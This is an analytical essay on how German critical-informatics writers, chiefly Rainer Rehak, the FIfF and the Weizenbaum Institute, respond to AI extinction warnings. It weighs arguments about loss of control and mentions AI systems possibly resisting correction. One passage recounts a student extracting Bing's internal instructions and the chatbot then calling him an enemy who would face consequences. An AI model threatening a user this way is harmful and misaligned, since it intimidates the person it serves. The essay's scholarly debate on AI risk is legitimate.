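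The conclusion does not follow, because a program may lack creativity in this sense and still cause a disaster, as the chip of June 1980 might have done by sending wrong digits. Fuchs-Kittowski's argument counts against the idea that machines will succeed humanity as a higher form of life, which was Weizenbaum's concern about Moravec. It counts much less against the possibility that machines in a position of great power will go wrong. He sees the danger in people who think of human beings as machines. He writes that earlier world wars reduced people to animals, and that they are now being reduced to machines as well.

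He also explains why his friend Weizenbaum could fill a church in Zurich with more than a thousand listeners. He writes that an expert can mobilise so many people only by treating all terrible developments as possible in principle and warning against them with full force. He was referring to disarmament, but Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell could use the same argument to defend an extinction warning.

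### Stefan Hügel on both sides

The December 2023 issue opens with a letter to the members from Hügel and Rainer Rehak. They quote the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and write that Bill Gates, Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others "skilfully" distract with it from the actual, current dangers of AI. Then they list these dangers:

- changes in the structure of the labour market;
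- exploitative supply chains for data, especially in the global South;
- growing power and productivity for a few firms;
- personalised surveillance;
- an endless wave of spam and fraud;
- the automated appropriation of cultural works;
- global dependence on a few suppliers;
- careless use in welfare systems and other sensitive areas;
- manipulation through AI-supported nudging, meaning small prompts that steer people's choices.

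Military AI is missing from the list, although the letter is mostly about Germany's rearmament and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The word "skilfully" also implies that the signatories meant to distract. Hügel and Rehak give no evidence for this, and it is less plausible for Hinton, who had left Google that same month to speak freely about the dangers, than for Altman, who had a company to run.

A few pages later Hügel takes the same warning more seriously. His essay on the opportunities and risks of AI first appeared in issue 242 of *vorgänge*, a civil rights journal of the Humanist Union. In a section on whether AI will replace human beings, he quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who expected that an AI able to improve itself without help would one day surpass people by more than people surpass snails. Hawking concluded that we must make sure beforehand that computers pursue goals in line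 with ours. Hügel writes that one may dismiss this as alarmist, but that it would probably not be wise to ignore the possibility.

He supports this by citing the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose book *The Imperative of Responsibility* is a classic of German environmental thought. Jonas demanded that people act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on Earth. Hügel concedes that Jonas probably did not have such machines in mind. But he argues that the rule would have to apply before humans lose control of events, and so before an advanced AI develops its own ethics and applies the demand for permanence to itself.

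Hügel's example of where this might lead is weaker than the principle. In early 2023 Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its internal instructions. Press reports about this apparently reached the chatbot, which later called him an enemy who would have to bear the consequences of his actions. Hügel asks whether this might be a primitive form of self-awareness. But a language model given hostile reports about itself can produce a hostile answer without wanting anything, because its training texts contain many such quarrels. Hügel is aware of this. He puts words like "recognised" in quotation marks, explains that these models choose the most probable next word, doubts that they will lead to AGI and leaves open how far such anecdotes can be generalised.

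Most of the essay is about present harms, from facial recognition to a Dutch program that wrongly flagged families for child benefit fraud and drove many of them into poverty. On military AI, he asks how an officer with very little time can do more than confirm the machine's recommendation, and how the officer could later justify overruling it. At the end he says that the risks to civil rights are serious enough even before one thinks of the "replacement" of human beings. But he also calls for an early-warning system for dangerous developments, and does not want it left to a few large platforms.

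Hügel's two positions don't contradict each other, since a well-founded warning can also distract. But the letter does not make this distinction. A member who read only the letter would learn that extinction by AI is a diversion, and would miss the essay's point that ignoring it would be unwise.

### From Rehak's essay to the promise of progress

The March 2024 issue printed Rehak's essay on power and myth in AI, which sets out the criticism at length. In his editorial, Hügel introduces it as a critical assessment of current stories about AI and quotes Rehak's view that a good AI will not save humanity and an evil one will not wipe it out. He then lists the dangers Rehak sees instead, this time including military use. He does not say whether he agrees, and the editorial is not a resolution of the association. He also introduces an article warning that it is "five to twelve" for a war in space.

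By the end of 2024 the editors had taken a milder position. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen euphorischen Erwartungen und dystopischen Szenarien* (2024) is a December issue on AI "between euphoric expectations and dystopian scenarios", with articles on work, women, ecology, finance, the military and today's many simultaneous crises. Hügel, Kreowski and Margita Zallmann, who edited this part of the issue, contrast the billions that states and companies spend on AI in the hope of future profits with warnings that AI threatens humanity as nuclear war and pandemics do. They write that both extremes seem "rather exaggerated" and that it makes more sense to arrive at realistic and well-founded assessments.

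Calling the warning "rather exaggerated" is a much weaker claim than the one in the 2021 brochure, which dismissed artificial superintelligence as crazy, because it allows that there may be some danger. The argument is also weak if it relies on the warning being one of two extremes. In 1983 the claim that a computer fault might end civilisation was an extreme position too, and the FIfF's founders did not look for a middle way between it and the defence ministries' assurances. The editors seem to want more than a middle way, since they ask contributors how useful and how threatening AI is.

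In the March 2026 issue, Markus Reinisch criticises the hopeful story about AI as a questionable narrative of progress in times of crisis. In the passage that Hügel quotes in the editorial, Reinisch says that people in a crisis want to know how progress can be shaped, who can take part in it and why social change sometimes fails to come. He says a story that glorifies AI, passes off speculation as fact and presents the technology as a saviour cannot answer these questions. The danger he describes comes from those who tell this story, and the passage is about promises of salvation, not warnings of extinction.

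Another contributor, the developer Sophia Robyn Merchant, offers one small example of how such promises spread. Someone had asked her to report on a developers' congress she had attended to learn to program with AI tools. She wrote that she had ended up with working code she barely understood, and compared herself to Frankenstein with his creature. The article was turned down because it was not the expected success story, and the FIfF printed it. Hügel took this as an example of how people create and fuel hype. But the case concerns ordinary advertising. Nobody tried to sell a product by warning about it, which is what critics accuse the signatories of doing.

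In his letter in that issue, Hügel returns to Petrov and the 1980s, when he thinks leaders in East and West gambled with everyone's future. He calls it cynical to present this "Russian roulette" as a political success today. He also mocks Peter Thiel, the American investor behind Palantir, who has been talking about the return of the Antichrist. If the worst happens, Hügel writes, at least a few people with money may be able to escape the apocalypse.

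### Is it consistent to fear war and not the machine?

Almost all of these writers accept that human beings could destroy themselves through war, but most either doubt that an out-of-control AI could destroy humanity or do not discuss it. An opponent may suspect a double standard, because the FIfF's critics of extinction warnings take the catastrophe they grew up with seriously and call extinction by AI a distraction.

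The best defence is that the nuclear danger is better documented. Nuclear weapons exist, governments have planned for their use, and there have been many false alarms. Every step from a faulty chip to a nuclear war is known, although the last one has never happened. In 2023 nobody could describe the path from a chatbot to human extinction in comparable detail. An organisation with few people and little money may reasonably work on the danger it can document.

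A second reason is that Bläsius and Siekmann specify who should act and how. They want governments to lower the alert level of their missiles and keep machines out of the decision to launch them. The May 2023 statement contained no demands on anyone, including the laboratory heads who signed it. Those signatories were also building the technology they warned about, which invited some suspicion.

Both arguments are sound, but they justify less than the letter of December 2023 claims. They support giving priority to war and asking the laboratories for concrete commitments, without showing that the other danger is imaginary. The argument from evidence holds only as long as the evidence stays the same, so anyone who relies on it has to keep looking at what AI systems do. The argument from responsibility hardly applies to the pause letter, which made specific demands.

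The nuclear argument poses the greater difficulty. It has three premises: complex software fails in ways that nobody foresees, decisions come too fast for people to check them, and people under pressure believe the machine. These would apply equally to AI systems that run a power grid, trade on financial markets or defend computer networks, if the people in charge came to depend on those systems. A FIfF member who accepts the case against automatic nuclear decisions has therefore already accepted that people can lose control to a machine without intentions. The remaining dispute is over how much damage this could do outside the military, and whether future systems might also resist attempts to correct them, which no early-warning computer ever did.

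False alarms also differ in the harm they can do. A government that reacts to a false report of missiles may kill millions of people, which is why Petrov was right to wait. A government that delays a training run because of an exaggerated warning about AI loses some months and some money. That difference favours Hügel's proposal of an early-warning system for AI, provided that the people it warns have time to think and make the decision themselves.

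## What exactly does the critique claim?

The fullest German statement of the criticism comes from Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute and co-chair of the FIfF. His essay *Zwischen Macht und Mythos* ("Between Power and Myth"; Rehak, 2023) examines the stories people tell about AI. It appeared on the sociology website Soziopolis in the same month as his letter with Hügel, and the FIfF's journal reprinted it the following March. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) revises and extends the essay in English for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. The journal printed that version too (FIfF-Kommunikation, 2025).

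Parts of the argument predate the 2023 warnings. FIfF-Kommunikation reprinted a chapter by Rehak in 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. In the same issue, Peter Brödner wrote that stories about AI had changed over fifty years but had always produced illusions.

Extinction is a small part of both of Rehak's later texts. He goes through eight common stories in 2023 and eleven in 2025, among them that AI is neutral, that it can predict crime and that it will end world hunger. He gives extinction by a superintelligence one sentence near the end. He cites the pause letter and the May 2023 statement in his notes, as examples of apocalyptic talk, but does not discuss what their signatories argued. His case against the warnings therefore has to be pieced together from several parts of the text:

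1. All existing AI systems are made for limited domains, and nothing solid suggests that AGI can be built on today's computers.
2. Acting requires intentions, which these systems lack.
3. People who describe AI as an actor hide the organisations that build and use it.
4. Stories about AI often serve commercial purposes.
5. Neither salvation nor extinction by a superintelligence is to be expected.
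6. The real dangers are ones that organisations are already causing.

Only the claims about AI's limited domains and lack of intentions could support the forecast that a superintelligence will neither save humanity nor wipe it out. The other claims concern how people talk about AI, who gains from it and what deserves attention. Someone who expects a superintelligence within ten years could accept all of those other claims.

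### Specialised systems, AGI and "Zeitgeist AI"

Rehak distinguishes domain-specific AI systems from artificial general intelligence (AGI). A domain-specific system handles one kind of task and is useless outside it. For example, a program that cools a data centre cannot put together a playlist, and a chess program cannot generate pictures. AGI would learn independently, think abstractly, and have creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions. He says all existing systems are "beyond doubt" domain-specific, including the large language models of OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

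Cooling and chess are easy cases, but a language model translates, summarises, and writes letters and programs without being rebuilt for each task. One could say its domain is text, but that includes a large part of office work. Rehak responded to this in 2025 with a new section on the term "general purpose". He grants that a language model gives some answer to any prompt and can help with programming, art and entertainment. But it takes a lot of knowledge of the context to tell whether an answer is useful, and some answers have been catastrophic, so he concludes that "general purpose" is a misleading marketing term. This is a fair warning about reliability, but a system that does many kinds of work unreliably is still not specialised in the way a chess program is.

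Rehak's definition of AGI also settles part of the dispute in advance. A machine might meet the Future of Life Institute's looser definition without feeling anything, but some of Rehak's evidence is about consciousness. To support his claim that there are no solid indications that AGI can be built on current computer architectures, he cites a news article in *Nature* about a quarrel over whether a theory of consciousness is pseudoscience, which is relevant only if AGI has to be conscious. He also cites critics who doubt more directly that a digital computer could have general intelligence, beginning with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), but he does not go through their arguments.

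He adds that researchers keep moving the milestones for AGI, from beating the world chess champion to, by 2023, writing text. Chess turned out not to need general intelligence, which supports his scepticism. But researchers gave up that goal because a machine had reached it, so the same history is also a reason to be careful about predicting what computers cannot do.

Rehak calls a third, looser use of the word "Zeitgeist AI". In this sense "AI" can mean almost anything digital, from statistics and apps to robots and the internet. Politicians use the word for self-driving cars, climate models and systems that reserve restaurant tables, although some of these contain little or no AI. He supports this well, citing a 2022 Bundestag report that public authorities often described projects as AI-based when they used conventional software, and a 2019 press report that 40 per cent of European "AI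 start-ups" did not use AI.

The confusion affects warnings as well as advertising. HIIG's *Von wegen „Todesmaschine“* (2026), a blog article from another Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, criticises a *Spiegel* cover story that compared AI with the atomic bomb. The magazine had grouped language models misused for cyberattacks, drones over Ukraine, autonomous fighter jets and Chinese robots under the image of a "death machine". This objection applies to the May 2023 statement, which refers only to "AI", but not to the pause letter, whose signatories named systems more powerful than GPT-4.

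### Why Rehak says that machines do not act

According to Rehak, anyone who acts has their own intention and an inner picture of the situation, could have done something else, decides consciously and bears responsibility. His tool claim is that AI systems merely behave, carrying out a purpose that somebody else has set. He thinks this is true even though they resemble large industrial plants more than simple tools, and he gives two main arguments for the claim.

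The first argument is that a computer program gives the same output for the same input. If ChatGPT answers the same question differently on different days, this is because its developers built in some randomness. The argument shows that varied answers are not a sign of free choice, but it does not show that the program lacks intentions. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether earlier causes determine everything people do, and many think people would still act intentionally even if earlier causes did.

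He also points out that manufacturers and operators change a system when it fails to serve its purpose, as one would with any tool. That is true of ordinary products, but the pause letter asked whether people might lose control of AI systems. His argument doesn't answer that question because it assumes people will always be able to correct the systems.

Rehak asserts that intention and an internal representation "are not present at all", but cites no study of what happens inside a trained network. He had explained in the 2023 essay that a language model can contain a statistical link between the words "capital", "Germany" and "Berlin", but that nobody can read this link directly from the model's countless parameters. If the parameters are that hard to read, it is also hard to be certain that nothing in them represents the situation.

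His claim about intentions is also conditional. He says that the results of AI systems come primarily from design decisions "as long as there is no AGI". He therefore leaves open whether a machine could ever act, and his case depends heavily on AGI not existing. His account of agency offers little reassurance to a reader who thinks AGI is close.

In 2025 Rehak added a section on autonomy. The Greek word described a self-governing city, but engineers used it in a more limited sense. A conveyor belt carries out fixed steps, while an "autonomous" machine has some freedom to choose the steps towards a goal set by others. He therefore prefers "automated driving" to "autonomous driving". The distinction is useful, but it doesn't rule out the danger that worries many people who issue extinction warnings, because a machine that chooses its own means to someone else's goal can choose harmful ones.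 His example of unexpected behaviour, the high-frequency trading crashes of 2012, supports this concern. He attributes the crashes to complex randomness or error, but that did not make the losses any smaller.

Rehak's argument about responsibility is much better. If a newspaper reports that AI is taking people's jobs, readers may see a force of nature, when in fact managers have decided that it would be more profitable to cut posts, automate the work or move production elsewhere. Rehak also says that a chatbot cannot lie, because a liar has to know the truth and depart from it on purpose. He concludes that people harmed by false output should make their claims against the companies. *Unverhältnismäßige KI?* (Rehak 2026) describes a company that tried to avoid such a claim. A Canadian airline's chatbot offered a customer a bereavement discount that did not exist, and the airline argued that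 the chatbot itself was responsible. The court held the airline liable. The case shows that companies do use the language of machine agency as an excuse, and that a court can reject it.

Rehak takes the idea further in his 2026 talk *AI as moral red herring in warfare*. He says that calling the Israeli military's Lavender system "AI-enabled targeted killing" is misleading and hides the actual goal of such systems, which in his view is to harm civilians. Showing that the phrase is misleading does not prove this accusation about commanders' intentions, and the Israeli military denies targeting civilians.

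### Concrete and sniffer dogs

Near the end of the 2023 essay, Rehak compares AI with concrete ("cement" in the English version), differential equations and sniffer dogs. He says the questions that arise when organisations use AI are new but not fundamentally different from those that arise when they use these other things. He means that one can ask the same questions of each, such as who is using it, for what purpose, who bears the consequences if it goes wrong and who is allowed to object. He also complains that people in AI like to present their technology as exceptional, and that this takes politics out of the discussion.

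The comparison works well for concrete, which does nothing by itself. The dog is a more interesting choice because it is not a tool in Rehak's sense. It wants things, notices what its handler cannot and sometimes bites, and the handler often has no idea why it reacted to a particular suitcase. Yet nobody holds the dog responsible for an unlawful search, and an owner is even more responsible for a dog known to be hard to control. Organisations can thus be fully responsible for something that has aims of its own, so Rehak could give up the claim that AI is a tool and still hold companies to account, which is the most useful part of his argument.

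He also calls large language models the nuclear power of the digital world, because they need so much money, data and labour that only powerful organisations can build and maintain them. Small, highly specialised systems, by contrast, could perhaps be controlled by the communities that use them. His comparison is about central control rather than accidents, although nuclear power is also the best-known example of a technology that can get out of control without having intentions.

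### Neither salvation nor extinction

A few lines later, Rehak writes that one should no more expect a powerful and therefore good AI to save humanity than an uncontrollable and therefore evil superintelligence to wipe it out. He cites the American investor Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* for the first expectation and the two warnings of 2023 for the second. The words "therefore evil" do not fit those warnings, neither of which attributes evil to a machine. People who fear a loss of control usually think that an indifferent machine would be dangerous enough.

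Rehak's phrase "is to be expected" is a judgment about likelihood, but he gives no estimate or time frame, and it matters a great deal whether he means the next five years or the next hundred. He also doesn't explain why a remote possibility of extinction would need no attention. In the preceding paragraph, he says that the complexity and controllability of AI systems must be kept in view, and that methods and regulations for this exist but the political will is missing. Many signatories of the warnings would agree with that.

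He also does not examine the literature behind the warnings, though other critics have. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review by Jascha Bareis and his team of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold but often unsubstantiated claims, such as models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points, and they say whether AI could escape human control remains highly contested. Their findings give Rehak's scepticism some of the support his own texts lack. However, the review covers only papers in two academic databases, and much of the argument about extinction has taken place in books and online essays.

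After the sentence on extinction, Rehak lists the consequences and dangers that he thinks society should discuss. The list largely matches the one in his letter with Hügel: changes in the labour market, exploitative data supply chains, the growing power of a few firms, surveillance, spam and fraud, the appropriation of cultural works, global dependence on a few suppliers, and careless use in the welfare state. He leaves out manipulation through nudging and adds military use and rapidly rising energy consumption. He also names lending, job applications and criminal proceedings among the areas where organisations use AI carelessly. The 2025 English version keeps most of the list but replaces global dependence with a "neo-colonial" reshaping of the world's computing infrastructure. These are present harms, and he cites sources for several, including investigations of Israeli targeting systems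 and research on the Dutch child benefits scandal. But the list is very mixed. Software that scores loan applicants may have little in common technically with a model that generates spam, so he comes close to using "AI" in the broad way that he criticises. He also does not rank the dangers or discuss whether any of them could grow into a catastrophe, which is a reasonable question, particularly about military use.

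The distraction claim is less prominent in these texts than one might expect. Rehak says that treating AI systems as actors draws attention away from the organisations responsible for them, and that dramatic contrasts between human and machine obscure questions of power. At the end he asks whether the focus on gigantic AI systems distracts from the real ingredients of a good life for all. In their letter, he and Hügel make the more specific accusation that prominent signatories of the May 2023 statement are skilfully using it to distract from present dangers. Rehak does not count newspaper articles, compare research budgets or look at how much time parliaments spent on each danger in either the essay or the English paper. He does not show that data workers' labour conditions would have received more attention if nobody had warned of extinction.

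He does suggest how distraction could work. In an additional passage in the 2025 paper, he argues that stories limit what people can imagine and so influence how engineers design AI and how governments regulate it. This is plausible, and researchers have studied it in the AI strategies of several governments. But the argument would apply equally to the story that extinction warnings are hype.

### Rehak's position in 2026

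Rehak's 2026 paper is a written statement for the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. A parliamentary commission heard him on 5 March, and the Weizenbaum Institute published the text in July. The commission had asked about data centres, their electricity and water use, and the economic benefits of AI. He doesn't mention extinction, but given those questions, the omission is weak evidence of whether he has changed his mind.

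His view of AGI has hardened, though. In 2023 he saw no "solid" indications that it could be built on current computer architectures, and now he sees none at all. He calls AGI purely hypothetical and here treats it as the same thing as artificial superintelligence. He also writes that all existing "and conceivable" systems are domain-specific. This goes much further than saying that no general system exists yet, and he offers no argument for it. It is also hard to reconcile with his description of AGI in the same paper, since he can evidently conceive of such a system. Perhaps he means only systems that one can realistically expect.

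Most of the paper is about the hype claim, for which he now has much more evidence. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51 per cent of chatbots' answers about the news. Experts who tested automatic summaries for Australia's financial regulator thought the summaries would create extra work because people would have to check them. In another study, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. That result is especially useful because it casts doubt on the enthusiastic user reports that companies like to quote.

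These tests examined particular products, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They show that companies promised too much for those products, but not what later ones will do. Rehak thinks newer versions will have the same faults, because these lie in the statistical architecture of language models. He says the basic problems remain in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and in "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, because benefits and problems grow together. He cites no study for this. Immediately after the programming study, he concedes that people expect further progress and refers to an Anthropic article, "Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes". A compiler translates a programming language into machine instructions, and writing one is serious work for professionals. The article is a company's account of its own product, but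 it deserved more than a passing reference.

His account of the finances has a similar weakness. He quotes Sam Altman, who said in 2019 that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might, and comments that little seems to have changed. OpenAI was making large losses at the end of 2025, as he says, but by then it was also selling subscriptions to a great many people, so Altman's description no longer fitted.

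Rehak wants governments to treat generative AI as a high-risk technology, economically and above all ecologically. He thinks efficiency rules will not be enough, because people use more computing when it gets cheaper. He calls for absolute limits on data centres' consumption, with priority for uses such as medicine or climate research over entertainment. The signatories of the pause letter had wanted governments to track large computing facilities and halt the training of the most powerful models. Their reasons differed from his, but strict limits on electricity and water could slow the same companies.

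### Who is supposed to profit?

Rehak has varied how firmly he links talk of AGI to business interests. In 2023 he wrote that people continue to discuss AGI despite the lack of evidence, and that this "has to do with" the business motives of economic actors, as well as with science fiction films. In 2025 he wrote that it "might be related" to them, and in 2026 that it "is connected" with them, which is firmer again. In the first two texts he supports the claim with a single newspaper report from April 2023, which said that Elon Musk had founded the AI company xAI despite having signed the letter calling for a pause.

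The report is good evidence that Musk was inconsistent. He may have wanted his competitors to stop so that he could catch up, or he may have believed in the danger and thought he would handle it better than others, as people who build dangerous things often do. Either way, he was one of thousands of signatories, and his case does not explain why professors without a company signed the letter.

In 2026 Rehak added a second source, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen invests in technology companies and promises that AI will bring abundance, so he is a good example of a businessman who talks up machine intelligence. But he fiercely opposes extinction warnings, and in the manifesto he lists "existential risk" among the ideas that have demoralised society. If the manifesto shows a commercial interest, it is in promoting optimism about AI. Rehak's sentence is about AGI talk in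 general, so it doesn't necessarily apply to extinction warnings.

In his discussion of jobs, he explains more fully how fear can be profitable. He writes that as long as people regard AI as a force of nature and fear mass unemployment, companies that sell AI products benefit, and so do employers who profit when frightened workers accept low wages. This mechanism is real, because employers have a reason to buy a machine that supposedly replaces workers, but it is less clear why a customer would want a machine that might kill everyone.

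The 2025 paper contains a better example, although Rehak uses it for something else. To show that OpenAI alone decides who benefits from its work, he quotes a January 2016 email that the company's founders published in 2024. In it, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote that it is "totally OK to not share the science". He feared that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous could use it to build an unsafe AI. A warning about dangerous AI thus justified secrecy that later became commercially valuable, whether or not he was sincere.

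Rehak does not claim in any of his three texts that the warnings serve American interests in particular. Most of the companies he names are American, but he also names the Beijing academy among the well-funded organisations that dominate the field. He comes closest to that claim in 2026, when he advises the state to reduce its dependence on cloud services, mobile platforms and office software before it spends more on AI. This advice is about what Germany should buy and has nothing to do with extinction. In Weizenbaum-Institut's *KI-Innovation beruht auf Commons, nicht Big Tech*, an interview with the researcher Sebastian Koth, the institute's interviewer says that AI nationalism in the United States is turning authoritarian under Trump and Musk. That remark explicitly criticises American power, but it is about the race for supremacy in AI.

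The plainest statement that the industry profits from extinction warnings comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates the social effects of automated decisions but does not belong to critical informatics. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, whose executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 to discuss how to respond to research on smoking. They called for more research in order to sow doubt about a danger that had already been found. Kayser-Bril writes that "Big AI" instead "floods the zone with potential future risks." Unlike Rehak (2025), he does not hedge the claim, but both accuse an industry rather than a country.

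His colleagues had taken a more moderate position a few months earlier. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, wrote that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks from AI seriously as well as current ones. They objected to extreme ideas about superintelligence, including promises of salvation and warnings of doom, because they thought these weakened effective regulation.

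## Have the Weizenbaum Institute and the Gesellschaft für Informatik adopted the critique?

Rainer Rehak works at the Weizenbaum Institute, which published his 2026 statement for the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, so readers could easily mistake his criticism for the institute's position. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) could similarly be mistaken for a supporter of the critique, because it made Joseph Weizenbaum an honorary member in 2003 and at least one FIfF author belongs to it. But the institute's researchers publish under their own names and do not have to agree with one another. The GI is a membership society whose presidium, a kind of governing council, makes decisions on behalf of the members, so it could in principle endorse or reject an extinction warning in the name of the whole profession.

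### The institute's brochure

The brochure *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence* (English edition dated May 2026) comes closer to a collective statement than Rehak's essays do. The institute published it, and the imprint also lists the Berlin state agency for civic education. But Christian Strippel wrote it, working with four collaborators, and it is not a declaration by the institute's directors. It explains Weizenbaum's ideas to general readers and applies them to today's AI.

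Strippel opens with the question that the extinction warnings raise: "Will computers one day surpass humans in intelligence?" He then asks whether they would threaten us if they did, or whether technical progress is our last hope against poverty, disease and climate change. He doesn't answer either question directly, but writes that such debates often feel like science fiction and that enthusiasm and scepticism have accompanied computers from the beginning.

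An information box in the Weizenbaum Institute's brochure is more definite. It explains "strong AI", which could think and learn independently, and the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes humanity's last invention because it would invent everything after that. Strippel writes that this "remains science fiction" because researchers have developed only "weak AI" for specific tasks. The German edition, Weizenbaum-Institut's *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen Mythos und Kritik*, is slightly more cautious, calling this *so far still* science fiction. Both editions' examples of weak AI range from automated driving to chatbots, though chatbots are an awkward example of a system for one specific task, as they were for Rehak.

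The brochure's main argument against predictions of superintelligence is historical. Weizenbaum mocked some of his colleagues as the "artificial intelligentsia", and Strippel recounts what they had promised:

- In 1955 John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed a two-month project on getting computers to solve problems then reserved for people.
- At the end of the 1960s Herbert Simon expected that computers would soon explain and simulate the behaviour of all people.
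- In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a superintelligence in less than ten years, and said we would be lucky if the computers kept us as pets.
- In 1988 Hans Moravec expected people to become immortal by uploading their minds.

None of this has happened, and Strippel hears similar predictions today. He names Sam Altman, who is certain that OpenAI is close to superintelligence; Ray Kurzweil of Google; and Geoffrey Hinton, who considers AI an existential threat. He supposes Weizenbaum would probably call them the new artificial intelligentsia.

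Seventy years of missed dates are a good reason to distrust the next one, and Altman needs to raise money for his company. But the record is more mixed than this list suggests. A few pages earlier, Strippel quotes Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that machines might one day compose elaborate pieces of music, and he says that people now use AI to create music. At least one bold prediction therefore came true, though it took well over a century. McCarthy's group wanted to make machines use language, which chatbots now do in some sense, even if they do not understand it. The history shows that experts are bad at predicting when advances will come, but it gives little guidance about what will eventually be possible.

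Hinton also fits badly in this group, since he resigned and warned people, whereas Minsky joked about becoming a pet. In the chapter on military use, Strippel presents the physicist Józef Rotblat as an example of a scientist who faced the consequences of his work. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when it became clear that the Nazis would not be able to make an atomic bomb. The parallel with Hinton is imperfect, since Rotblat left before the bomb existed and Hinton left after decades of building the technology. But since Strippel admires Rotblat, he should at least explain why he groups Hinton with the salesmen.

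In the same chapter, Strippel refers to the May 2023 statement without scorn. He says that well-known researchers and industry leaders compared the potential danger of AI with that of the atomic bomb, and that some have called for an international authority like the one that oversees nuclear energy. He explains that the comparison comes easily because both technologies have civilian and military uses, and their developers have to consider both. He then turns to drones in Ukraine, the Israeli army's targeting systems in Gaza and the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons. He uses the extinction warning to introduce AI's military uses, although Rehak and Stefan Hügel had called the same statement a skilful distraction.

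Most of the brochure is about present harms. It describes lithium mining that uses up and salts the drinking water of the Atacama Desert, coltan mines whose profits finance civil war in the Congo, and data workers in Kenya, Pakistan and India who earn about two dollars an hour. A less familiar example is parcel delivery, where companies have promised for years that robots and drones would soon bring parcels faster. According to Strippel, delivery times did fall, but mainly because drivers worked faster for fear that a machine would replace them. Strippel cites no study, and online retailers had other reasons to press for speed. Still, the example shows how a prediction about machines can hurt people before the machines exist, and it is a better argument for taking AI myths seriously than the list of failed forecasts.

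The brochure also contains a demand more radical than the pause letter, whose signatories were content to keep the existing models. Strippel asks whether a society should put its democracy at risk, through endless fabricated texts and images, just to be able to produce them at the touch of a button. He thinks Weizenbaum would have said no and advised against developing this technology further. Because Strippel attributes the proposal to the late Weizenbaum and attaches no policy to it, it is hard to say whether the institute would support it.

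Of the critique's four claims, the brochure contains the hype claim in full and the distraction claim in a mild form. Strippel writes that Weizenbaum's perspective encourages people to look less at the changes AI might bring and more at the injustices it might reinforce, but he does not accuse anyone of using extinction warnings to draw attention away from these injustices. On business interests, he notes that AI research has moved from public universities to commercial companies. He also describes the "Californian ideology", a belief in free markets and new technology as saviours, which people still invoke against regulation. This ideology concerns the promises of technology, and Strippel does not say that companies profit from warnings of doom. He also does not argue at any length that AI is only a tool.

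At the end he gives readers questions to ask when someone praises AI, about how people are portrayed, who gains and who suffers, and whether a problem is technical or social. None of them is about whether people could lose control of a system. The reading list is similarly one-sided. It includes *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna and works by other critics of the technology industry, but no book that makes the case for extinction risk.

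The institute also publishes the *Weizenbaum Journal of the Digital Society*. In 2023 the journal published an English translation of media scholar Bernhard Pörksen's 2000 interview with Weizenbaum, and in 2024 it published "Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence" by Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski. The titles show which subjects interest the editors, but scholarly articles represent only the views of the people who wrote them.

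### What the GI has put first

The GI does not appear to have passed any resolution on the 2023 extinction warnings. Its priorities therefore have to be inferred from its other publications, and it matters who was speaking in each.

The best-known list, published in the Gesellschaft für Informatik's press release *KI-Fachleute benennen 10 Zukunftsfragen der KI-Entwicklung im Wissenschaftsjahr 2019* (2019), predates the extinction warnings. It contains ten questions for the future of AI research and came out of #KI50, a GI project that was part of the federal research ministry's year of science events. Members, experts and the public could submit questions online, and a jury of 18 specialists from several disciplines chose ten. Christine Regitz, then a vice-president of the GI, chaired the jury, but the presidium did not draw up the list.

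The jury asked how to make automated decisions understandable, how to prevent surveillance by the state and business, and how to prevent discrimination by machines. It also asked which decisions AI systems should be allowed to make, and who is morally and legally responsible for them. Other questions were about energy and resources, quality standards and education, and one purely technical question was about combining different kinds of machine learning. Several of these subjects also appear in the lists of present harms that writers for the FIfF drew up after 2023.

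None of the questions is about whether machines might surpass people or escape their control. The second comes closest, since it concerns how to design AI systems safely and rule out critical malfunctions. That could include extinction risk, although in 2019 most of the jury was probably thinking of cars, medical devices and industrial plants. The omission is some evidence of what German experts found urgent at the time, but it cannot count as a rejection of warnings that nobody had yet published in that form.

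Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Jahresbericht 2022/2023* (2023), which Regitz, by then president, presented to the members in Berlin on 26 September 2023, is more informative about the months after the warnings. In her foreword, she says that the society has spent much of the year thinking about the future, and she mentions young researchers, climate neutrality, computer science in schools, research data and the ethical development of AI. The annual conference had the motto "Designing Futures". She doesn't mention the pause letter or the May statement, although newspapers had covered both for months.

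Two of the GI's projects in that report deal directly with AI. The first is the AI Camp, a convention for young researchers and artists, which the GI ran with the research ministry. The main event took place on 26 April 2023, five weeks after the date on the pause letter. The organisers wanted to cover everything that was deeply changing the world, and chose sustainability, digital colonialism, art and media, society and health as themes. A panel discussed AI systems in times of crisis. The mascot was a Furby, a 1990s talking toy that people once suspected of spying on its owners.

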